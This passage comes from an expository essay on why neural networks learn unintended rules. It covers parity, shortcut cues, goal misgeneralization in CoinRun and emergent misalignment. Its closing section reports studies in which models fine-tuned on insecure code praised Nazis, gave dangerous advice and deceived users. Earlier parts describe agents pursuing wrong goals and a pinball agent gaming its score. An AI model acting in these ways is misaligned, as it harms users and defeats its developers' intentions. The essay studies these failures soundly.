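where C is a constant. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so if r is 0.1, the loss falls by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷. A path downhill exists, but the loss is so flat that gradient descent could take an extremely long time to follow it.

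The proof establishes that a rule can be hard to learn even when the loss has no bad local minima. However, it applies to tree tensor networks, and some ordinary neural networks have bad local minima. It also describes the shape of the loss without showing that training passes near these saddle points.

### Sharp minima in transformers

Transformers have particular trouble with parity, although they can represent it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that they need at least two layers to do so, because the average sensitivity of the rules one layer can compute grows little faster than the square root of the input's length. The known two-layer solutions use unusual design choices, but the researchers construct a four-layer solution without them.

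*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why training has trouble finding such solutions. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If an average covers n bits about equally, flipping one of them changes it by only about 1/n, and the network has to amplify this into a different answer. It can do this with layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences. But a slight change to the parameters usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, and the amplification disappears.

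A transformer that computes parity on long inputs therefore occupies a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply on all sides. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by making a tiny random change to the parameters and averaging the squared change in the output. For a rule with outputs +1 and −1, they prove that this quantity, in the limit of long inputs, is at least

average sensitivity / n,

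apart from a correction that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. For parity the ratio is 1. A network that output 0 for every input would also have a mean squared error of 1, so the tiny change leaves the network about as wrong as one that ignores its input. For majority the ratio approaches zero, and the theorem does not predict a sharp minimum.

The researchers trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for three other tasks: computing the majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean.

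Transformers can learn parity on 25 bits, though with difficulty. Hahn and Rofin report 39 runs that did so, and in these runs the loss fell suddenly just as the sharpness jumped. A network that has learned parity at this length may still fail on longer inputs, because even a very small error in the parameters eventually matters. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the route training takes. It also covers only transformers in which every position can draw on the whole input, whereas most language models let each position draw only on earlier ones.

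### The volume of parameter space that a rule occupies

Another way to estimate how hard a rule is to find is to consider how many parameter settings produce it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by counting the inputs with sensitivity zero, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. For three bits, majority has two such inputs, 000 and 111, and parity has none.

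They prove that a transformer with random parameters has, with probability 1, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero once the input length N is large enough. Here D is the width of the network and L is its number of layers. Parity never has such inputs, so the parameter settings that compute it at every length have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.

Random transformers favour insensitive rules much more strongly than a random choice among all possible rules would. A rule chosen at random from all possible rules has, on average, one input of sensitivity zero, whatever the input length, and about a 37% chance of having none.

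The theorem concerns random parameters. Kövér and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that its conclusion extends to trained networks. Training could in principle find a rule that occupies zero volume in parameter space, just as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl comes to rest at a single point, which also has zero volume. Kövér and colleagues cite research linking the volume a rule occupies to how well trained networks generalise to it. Their own transformers failed to learn parity on 100-bit inputs.

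For majority, the paper offers only a conjecture that the parameter settings that compute it have positive volume. About 84% of all 101-bit inputs have sensitivity zero under majority, so the theorem does not exclude majority, and every transformer trained on it in the paper's experiments learned it perfectly. But having many inputs with sensitivity zero may not be enough to make a rule learnable.

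The guarantee holds only for input lengths that are "large enough." For a transformer with four layers and a width of 256, the exponent is about 26.9, so for 100-bit inputs the formula requires more than 10⁵³ inputs of sensitivity zero. Only about 10³⁰ inputs of that length exist, so the guarantee cannot apply there. For this network, it cannot apply below 207 bits, and it may not apply until inputs are much longer.

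Copying the first bit shows why this caution is necessary. Like parity, that rule has no inputs of sensitivity zero, so the theorem implies that transformers must fail on it when inputs are long enough. Yet all the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained on the rule learned it perfectly at 100 bits. The theorem therefore cannot explain why transformers learned this rule but not parity at that length. The weak gradients and sharp minima are better candidates.

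Results for unlimited lengths can also depend on small differences in definition. Kövér and colleagues prove that under the usual form of layer normalisation, which adds a small constant to prevent division by zero, no transformer can recognise any non-constant rule at every length. This seems to contradict the four-layer solution for parity, partly because Kövér and colleagues require the network's confidence to stay above a fixed minimum, while Kozachinskiy and colleagues require only that the right answer score highest.

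### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven general theories of what transformers can do predict for tasks such as majority, parity, binary addition, matching brackets and looking up items in a list. Six of the theories describe what a transformer can express, and only Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory is about learning.

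The researchers then trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 items. They counted a task as easy if, at the largest input size, any run covered at least 90% of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy. By this standard, 8 of the 19 tasks were easy and 11 were hard. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were right.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Correct "hard" predictions | Correct "easy" predictions |
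|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head selects one earlier position | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | A shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier positions meeting a condition | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
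| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later input | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | Highly sensitive rules have sharp minima | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Altogether, 34 of 40 predictions of difficulty were right, compared with 47 of 83 predictions of ease. We would expect this if training often misses rules that a network can express, because an "easy" prediction usually means that some suitable setting of the parameters exists, or merely that the theory does not rule one out.

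No theory fitted every task. C-RASP did best, with 16 of 19 predictions correct, but it wrongly predicted that transformers would fail to look up an item in a list. Theories in which attention selects a limited number of positions wrongly predicted failure on majority, which needs information from every position. The scores depend on the choice of tasks. Someone who predicted "hard" every time would have been right 11 times out of 19, more often than TC⁰ or MPC.

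A theory can also predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP predict that transformers will fail on parity because transformers cannot express it at every input length. But the small transformers failed on inputs of just 8 bits, which allow only 256 different inputs. Even on their 65,536 training examples, their accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs. A lookup table with 256 entries would have answered every input correctly, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training.

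Hahn and Rofin's successful runs at 25 bits used a different kind of transformer, loss and position encoding. Which rules a network can learn depends on such choices, and the theories mostly leave them out.

### Intermediate steps

A network may easily learn to compute a rule in several steps even when it can't learn to compute it in one. To compute parity one bit at a time, a network can keep a running answer and flip it whenever the next bit is 1. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of input length. Hahn and Rofin prove that sensitivity per step stays bounded for any such procedure with a fixed number of possible states. When they trained a transformer to write out the running answers, its sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

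Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar benefit in a task with pictures. Each example contained several small images of a line that sloped up or down, and the label was a parity of the slopes. They trained one network on the final label alone and another on the slope of each line as well. The advantage of the extra labels grew rapidly with the number of images, until the network without them made no progress even with eight times as many training steps.

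In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper limit on a transformer's error on new inputs. For parity, the limit grows linearly with the input's length if the network writes out intermediate steps and exponentially if it does not. They assume an idealised learner that fits the data with small parameters and a flat minimum, so they do not address whether gradient descent would find such a solution. A high upper limit also does not prove that the error is high.

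Tests on language models point the same way. Altabaa and colleagues first tested five pretrained models with reasoning turned off, so that the models had to answer immediately. The models solved only two kinds of task at 128 items: checking whether a list contains a given symbol and checking whether a graph contains a given connection. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solved most of the tasks at that size, though not binary addition or matching brackets. (The bracket failures may have come from the unusual answer format.)

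Even with recorded steps, some procedures are easier to learn than others. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared two ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search examines all the neighbours of the current points at once, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. Networks learned breadth-first search more easily, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the length and complexity of the recorded steps. They suggest that gradient descent favours procedures that can run largely in parallel, but call this hypothesis preliminary.

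Supervising the steps also requires developers to know what the steps should be. If they get a step wrong, they add a new gap between the intended concept and the data.

### Curricula and pretraining

A curriculum presents easier examples before harder ones. A short calculation shows why this might help with parity. Suppose that k bits matter and that each bit of the input is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Changing one of the relevant bits from 0 to 1 then changes the probability of the label 1 by

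(1 − 2p)^(k − 1).

Changing an irrelevant bit has no effect. If p is 1/2, as in the experiments on random parities, the formula gives zero, so no single bit helps predict the label. If ten bits matter and p is 0.05, the probability rises from about 31% to 69%. Inputs with few 1s therefore reveal which bits matter, and developers could start with these before moving on to random inputs, without changing the rule or its labels.

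The calculation shows only that the easier inputs contain a useful signal. A network might not use it, or might lose what it learned when the inputs change. Developers also need to know something about the rule to decide which inputs are easy.

Pretraining changes the starting point, so results about randomly initialized networks no longer apply directly. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests without reasoning, the best pretrained language models could tell whether a graph contained a given connection, which the small transformers had failed to learn. But none could reliably find the majority of 128 bits, which the small transformers had learned. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the language models were also much larger, divided their input differently and saw only three solved examples of each task.

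The small transformers' failure on graph connections was simpler to fix. The task became learnable when the researchers labeled every possible connection instead of giving one answer per graph. The rule was the same, but each example gave the network more information about it.

### What the network learns instead

If training cannot find the intended rule, it still produces some rule, and that rule may score well. For example, a lamp might be controlled by 30 switches and be on whenever an odd number of them are up. Developers want a network to predict the lamp's state from the switches. In their records, each switch is up only 1% of the time, independently of the others.

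Suppose a network cannot learn parity but can learn the rule "on if exactly one switch is up". This rule is wrong only when an odd number of switches, three or more, are up. That happens in about 0.3% of the records, so the rule scores about 99.7% on held-out data. If someone later sets every switch at random, the rule almost always predicts "off" and is right only half the time. More records of the same kind would not help, and the labels cannot be improved because they are all correct already.

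This can have a different cause from the shortcuts that simplicity bias produces, though it looks similar. Simplicity bias may steer training toward one of several rules it could reach, whereas here the best rule that training can reach differs from the intended one.

Hahn and Rofin observed a related substitution when they trained transformers on random rules over 10 bits. They used 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs for training, then recorded the transformers' answers on all of them. The learned rules were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when the training set was small. Missing data allowed this substitution, since a random rule's answers on the training inputs give no clue to its answers on the rest, but the transformers consistently filled the gaps with less sensitive rules.

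A substitute can also resemble the intended procedure. Saldyt and Kambhampati describe earlier work on ALTA, a system that translates programs into transformer parameters. That work compared a trained transformer with two programs for parity. One updates a running answer and works at any length. The other adds up all the bits and then checks whether the total is odd. The trained transformer behaved like the second program. The two programs can agree on every input of the lengths used in training and still give different answers on longer ones.

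Researchers can identify optimization error by translating a program directly into a network's parameters. If the translated network has a lower loss than the trained network on the same data, training failed to find a better rule that was available. The test requires someone to write the intended rule as a program, and developers usually use neural networks because they cannot do that.

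## Experiments in which the right rule is known

For some tasks, researchers can write the intended rule as a program and still train a network on examples of it. They build training data that a second rule fits as well, or nearly as well, and test the network on inputs where the two rules give different answers. The stars and moons experiment followed this design. Because the researchers set the right answer in advance, they can rule out a misunderstood purpose or a careless annotator as the cause of a failure.

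The test has to separate the two rules cleanly, and experimenters can easily miss a cue. Geirhos and colleagues recount how rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by telling subtle shades of paint apart, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the shades apart when the researchers controlled for smell.

### Logic puzzles that BERT could have solved

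In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts about a person called Alice and some rules, and asks whether another statement follows. For example, suppose that Alice is kind and calm, that kind people are brave, and that people who are both brave and calm are loyal. It follows in two steps that Alice is loyal. The puzzles used 5 to 30 adjectives, needed at most six steps and followed fixed sentence patterns, so solving them required no knowledge of the world.

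A short procedure solves every such puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats. The researchers set BERT's parameters by hand to carry out this procedure. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer performs one round of deduction. This network solved every puzzle that needed ten or fewer steps, so BERT has more than enough capacity to represent the intended rule.

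The researchers then trained BERT in the ordinary way. Drawing puzzles uniformly was unsuitable because more than 99.99% of all possible puzzles have the maximum number of adjectives and rules, so they generated puzzles in two other ways. In "rules first" sampling, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In "answers first" sampling, they randomly chose which statements were true and then picked facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any puzzle in the class. Each data set had 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at every depth from zero to six steps.

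| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
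| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

When the sampling changed, the accuracy of the network trained on rules-first puzzles fell from 95.5% to 57.3% on the deepest puzzles, where random guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds of puzzle seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy on the deepest puzzles fell to 55.2% when the researchers adjusted the answers-first method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

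The hand-built network would score 100% in every row, so the trained networks had learned some other rule. The rules-first network did almost equally well on both kinds of puzzle when the proof was short, so it may have learned something close to deduction for those cases. The answers-first network had not learned this, since its score dropped to 53.0% on two-step puzzles of the other kind.

### Why the puzzles contain cues

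One cue is the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules more often have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Rule length is another cue, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

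Surgical ink and crowd workers' writing habits got into data sets because of how people collected the data. The puzzle cues follow from the logic itself and appear in any sample unless someone deliberately builds it to exclude them. But the strength of the link between cue and answer depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on the link in one sample makes mistakes in another.

To check whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rules-first data in which this number gave almost no information about the answer. The network trained on the original data scored 88.3% on the deepest of these balanced puzzles, compared with 95.5% before balancing. A network trained on the balanced data did better on answers-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% at six steps compared with 57.3% for the original network, but most of the failure remained.

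Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the puzzles with some combination of cues have the answer "true", and that p is above one half. To balance them, the researchers can keep all the "false" puzzles and an equal number of "true" ones, which is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total. They therefore have to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles as they want to keep. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true", so balancing them requires about five times as many. Among those that also had rules of a certain average length, the share was 97.5%, which requires 20 times as many. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raised the share to 99.1%, and the requirement to about 56 times. Researchers would also have to think of every cue, and a network can combine cues in ways that nobody would think to check.

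Deduction still scores higher on the training data than any of these cues, so the wrong rule is not the best one. As with parity, the failure comes from training and might also depend on making the network answer in one pass. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a network that writes out each deduction would learn the procedure, so their result provides little evidence about current models that reason in steps.

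### Digits joined to vehicles

The puzzles contained cues that the researchers had not planted. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) planted one deliberately, which let them control how simple it was. They made each image by placing two small pictures one above the other, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the images by either the digit or the vehicle.

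The researchers trained four standard image classifiers and then replaced one half of each test image at a time with a random picture of the same kind. Replacing the vehicles had no effect on the networks' answers and almost none on their confidence. Replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles could be learned, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use.

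A network that reads only the digit makes no mistakes on the data in this experiment, so the labels give it no reason to prefer the vehicle. Shah and colleagues therefore also built artificial data in which the simple cue was less accurate than the others. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. The simple cue needed one cut-off and could predict 95% of the labels. Each of the other cues could predict every label but needed six cut-offs, because the classes alternated across seven bands. The networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%.

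Two common remedies also failed on these data sets. One was averaging the answers of several networks, which failed because every network had learned the same simple cue. The other was adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* repeated the experiment in 2024 with ten classes, each pairing one digit with one kind of object. On examples that broke this pairing, the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time.

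Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a small network use the vehicle. The method relies on the observation that a few directions in each layer's weight matrix account for most of what the layer computes. Yunis trained a four-layer network, recorded the three strongest directions in each layer, and trained a new network that could not use them. Each further round forbade more directions.

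In the early rounds, swapping the digits in the test images made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles made almost no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images. Muon, an optimiser that lacks one form of simplicity bias, did not produce this change by itself.

The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary held-out images, because vehicles are harder to tell apart than digits. The method uses no information about which half of the image matters, so someone who knows the purpose still has to choose among the resulting networks. It steers each new network away from whatever the earlier ones learned, even if the first one learned the intended rule.

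The method did not work in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of image classifiers and tested how well their internal features could be used to classify images from new classes. Groups trained with forbidden directions reached 30.4% accuracy, about the same as the 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting points. A second method, which penalised each network for representing images the way an earlier one did, reached 35.7%. The second method brought no improvement in language models.

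### An agent that ran past the coin

The same design works in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right end of the level.

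When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, whatever the random seed. In training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward. The researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

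An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, which makes a raw success rate misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an independent replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. That agent could find coins anywhere in a level, although it had never trained with one near the start.

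A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. They then placed the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent regularly gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

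### The tank detector, and how common such cues are

In a much-repeated but probably untrue story, a military network seemed to detect tanks hidden in forests. Its developers had photographed the tanks on sunny days and the empty forests on overcast days, and the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the story in an experiment. They took CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of captioned images, and fine-tuned it on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests. It separated the training pictures perfectly. The researchers then ranked new pictures in which brightness was a less reliable guide. At the end of the ranking where the tanks should have been, most of the pictures had no tank. CLIP could probably recognise tanks before the fine-tuning, but it still learned to use brightness as a shortcut.

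The researchers then used their company's software to look for a second rule that also fitted the training labels. They examined the new pictures on which the two rules disagreed most and could tell at a glance which rule found tanks. Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures and do not explain how the software works, so the experiment shows that such a rule can be recovered, but not how reliably.

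In the images, the game and the tank pictures, researchers supplied the misleading cue themselves. Such experiments cannot tell a developer how likely the same failure is in an ordinary project. That likelihood is the product of three shares:

share of data sets with a strong cue × share of those cues that networks adopt × share of adopted cues that fail in use.

If these shares were, to use invented numbers, 30%, 80% and 50%, then 12% of networks would fail in this way. Planting a cue sets the first share to 100%, and breaking it in the test sets the last to 100%. An experiment that does both measures only the middle share, and only for cues as strong and simple as the planted one. The digit in the joined images always matched the label, which few cues in natural data do.

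Researchers plant cues partly because they cannot list all the cues in a natural data set and count how many of them networks use. Such a list would require a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that none exists, which is why earlier studies used half-artificial images whose features were easy to identify.

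Natural data contain some strong cues. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a picture's background helps predict whether it shows a cow. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The problem therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but this example does not show how often.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The experiments so far tested networks on the task they were trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has also learned the structure that explains its predictions. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million of these solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in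 the planets' positions.

If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to learn other quantities that follow from the same laws. The researchers therefore trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

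m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. When the researchers repeated the search on a predictor that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in every sample.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A program that searches for a simple formula will return one even when the predictions follow no simple law, and the formula it returns may then change with the sample.

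The comparison also puts the network at a disadvantage, because the comparison predictor received the planet's mass directly. The force depends on that mass, but the positions contain little information about it, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. This could explain some of the network's errors in the strength of the force, but not why some of the formulas leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

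Experiments with the board game Othello showed more clearly what a network can learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained the networks on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer when different lists of moves led to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random parameters scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves had not taught the transformer to treat identical positions alike.

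When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the true board. The network had kept enough of the position to work out which moves were allowed. This rule works well for predicting legal moves and became inadequate only when the researchers asked the network to reconstruct the board.

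Whether the orbit network has a specification gap also depends on its purpose. It has learned almost exactly the intended rule if it is meant to predict where a planet will be next month, but not if it is meant to discover physics. Measuring its accuracy on orbits would never show whether it had learned the physics.

### Rules for which people have no concept

So far, any departure from the researchers' rule has counted as a failure. That is fair for the logic puzzles, where the rules of deduction determine every answer. In other tasks, a network might depart from the human rule because it has learned a better one.

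Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the possibility that a network succeeds because it tracks a real property of the world for which people do not yet have a concept. This is the opposite of what happened with Clever Hans, the horse in the title, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle signs from its trainer. Researchers often liken shortcut-using networks to Clever Hans.

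Physics has some partial precedents. In one experiment that Boge discusses, physicists trained a network to recognise simulated particle collisions from basic measurements. They then altered the data so that the mass of a decayed particle no longer helped to identify the collisions. In the simpler of two simulations, the network's performance fell to the level of guessing. The network had been using information about the mass, which physicists calculate from the basic measurements, even though they had not given it the mass directly.

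In another experiment, a network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's motion while using only three internal numbers to represent the pendulum. One number came to track how quickly the swing died away, another tracked the stiffness of the spring in the pendulum's equation, and the third was almost unused. The physicists could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to compare the numbers with. If SciNet had found a property unknown to physics, its numbers would have been much harder to interpret. Boge argues that such properties are likely, but these experiments contain no confirmed example.

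A similar dispute concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, a change too faint for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whom Boge quotes, trace the weakness to "well-generalizing features in the data", meaning faint patterns that help to predict what a new picture shows. Many people instead take such failures as proof that the network had learned meaningless patterns. On Ilyas and colleagues' view, the patterns seem meaningless because people judge two pictures to be similar by other standards.

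If so, a difference from the human concept is not enough to show that a network is wrong. It is better to judge a rule by its purpose, and the same rule can suit one purpose but not another. Boge describes a network that earned very high scores at a pinball video game by repeatedly nudging the table so that the ball kept triggering one switch. This worked well in the video game, but on a real machine it would soon end the game.

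Sometimes developers have not decided what they want in enough detail to judge whether a behavior is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained one of their maze agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is an error depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward was the same for both.

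Whether it is a mistake to rely on an unfamiliar cue depends on whether the cue keeps predicting the answer wherever people use the network, and whether anyone has a reason to tamper with it. In the tank example, brightness stopped predicting the answer as soon as the weather changed. A faint pattern in telescope images may be a good guide to a galaxy's type, since nobody gains by disguising a galaxy. The same kind of pattern would be a poor basis for a spam filter or for the forum's filter for abusive comments, because people who want to get past the filter could learn to alter the pattern.

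Developers can check whether a cue is real without understanding it. If a network reads tissue samples better than doctors do, developers can test it on samples from other hospitals, other scanners and later years. Continued success is evidence that the cue is real. However, as Boge notes, guarding against shortcuts requires some idea of which features a network might be using. Developers who cannot name the cue do not know which change of hospital or scanner would make it unreliable, so they may never test for that change.

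## Experiments on what language models take from fine-tuning data

Most networks in the experiments so far started from random parameters. Developers of language models usually start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from a huge and varied collection. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the responses they want. Pretraining has already taught the model a lot about which statements tend to come from the same kind of writer, so a narrow set of examples can act as evidence of a broad trait.

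*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives one account of how this happens. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If the fine-tuning examples fit a different character better, fine-tuning moves the model towards it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why more examples may not help. Suppose the fine-tuning examples contain insecure code. Before fine-tuning, a malicious assistant is 10,000 times less probable than a careful one, and an assistant that is careless only about code is a million times less probable than the careful one. Both write insecure code ten times as often as the careful assistant, so each example makes both ten times more probable relative to it. After ten examples, the malicious assistant is a million times more probable than the careful one. It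 is still 100 times more probable than the assistant that is careless only about code, and would be even after 10,000 examples, because the two predict the examples equally well.

Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but the problem is the same underspecification as before.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant's code had security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, using "misalignment" to mean behavior that goes against the developers' intentions.

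A second language model scored the answers, and the rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One kind was trained on secure code given in answer to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned. Because the second kind was trained on the same insecure code, the flaws in that code could not by themselves explain the original models' harmful answers.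 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the gradients that the insecure code produces with and without the legitimate purpose in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposing directions, although the model was learning to produce the same code.

A developer who used the insecure examples to teach a coding style would know exactly what each example contained and still be wrong about what they taught. The data set implicitly taught the model to "write code like this", but also to "be an assistant that harms its users", because no example showed the assistant behaving well elsewhere. When the request included a reason for the insecure code, the same answers were weaker evidence of a harmful assistant.

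Later tests found that models trained on the teaching examples can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these examples and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they wrapped the questions in text that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the teaching frame did not reduce misalignment in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned with the frame and 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

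Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the main result in GPT-4o but not in most open models. They tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two models became more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in both runs, and three more did so in one run. Apart from an untuned version of one of them, those two were the only open models tested with more than 200 billion parameters. Size may therefore matter, though two models are weak evidence.

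Other data produce the effect more widely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and tested them on 3,202 items outside the training topic. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers changed very little, so the effect probably did not come from the test questions or from fine-tuning in general. Two models that misbehaved equally often overall could do so in quite different ways, for example by deceiving users or giving dangerous instructions. The researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

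### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit the data by becoming reckless only about medicine or by becoming reckless in general. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models represent the narrow and broad solutions distinctly and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. The description-length account offers a possible reason. If a pretrained model already represents reckless speakers, behaving like one may take only a small change, whereas the narrow rule also needs a condition that limits the recklessness to medicine.

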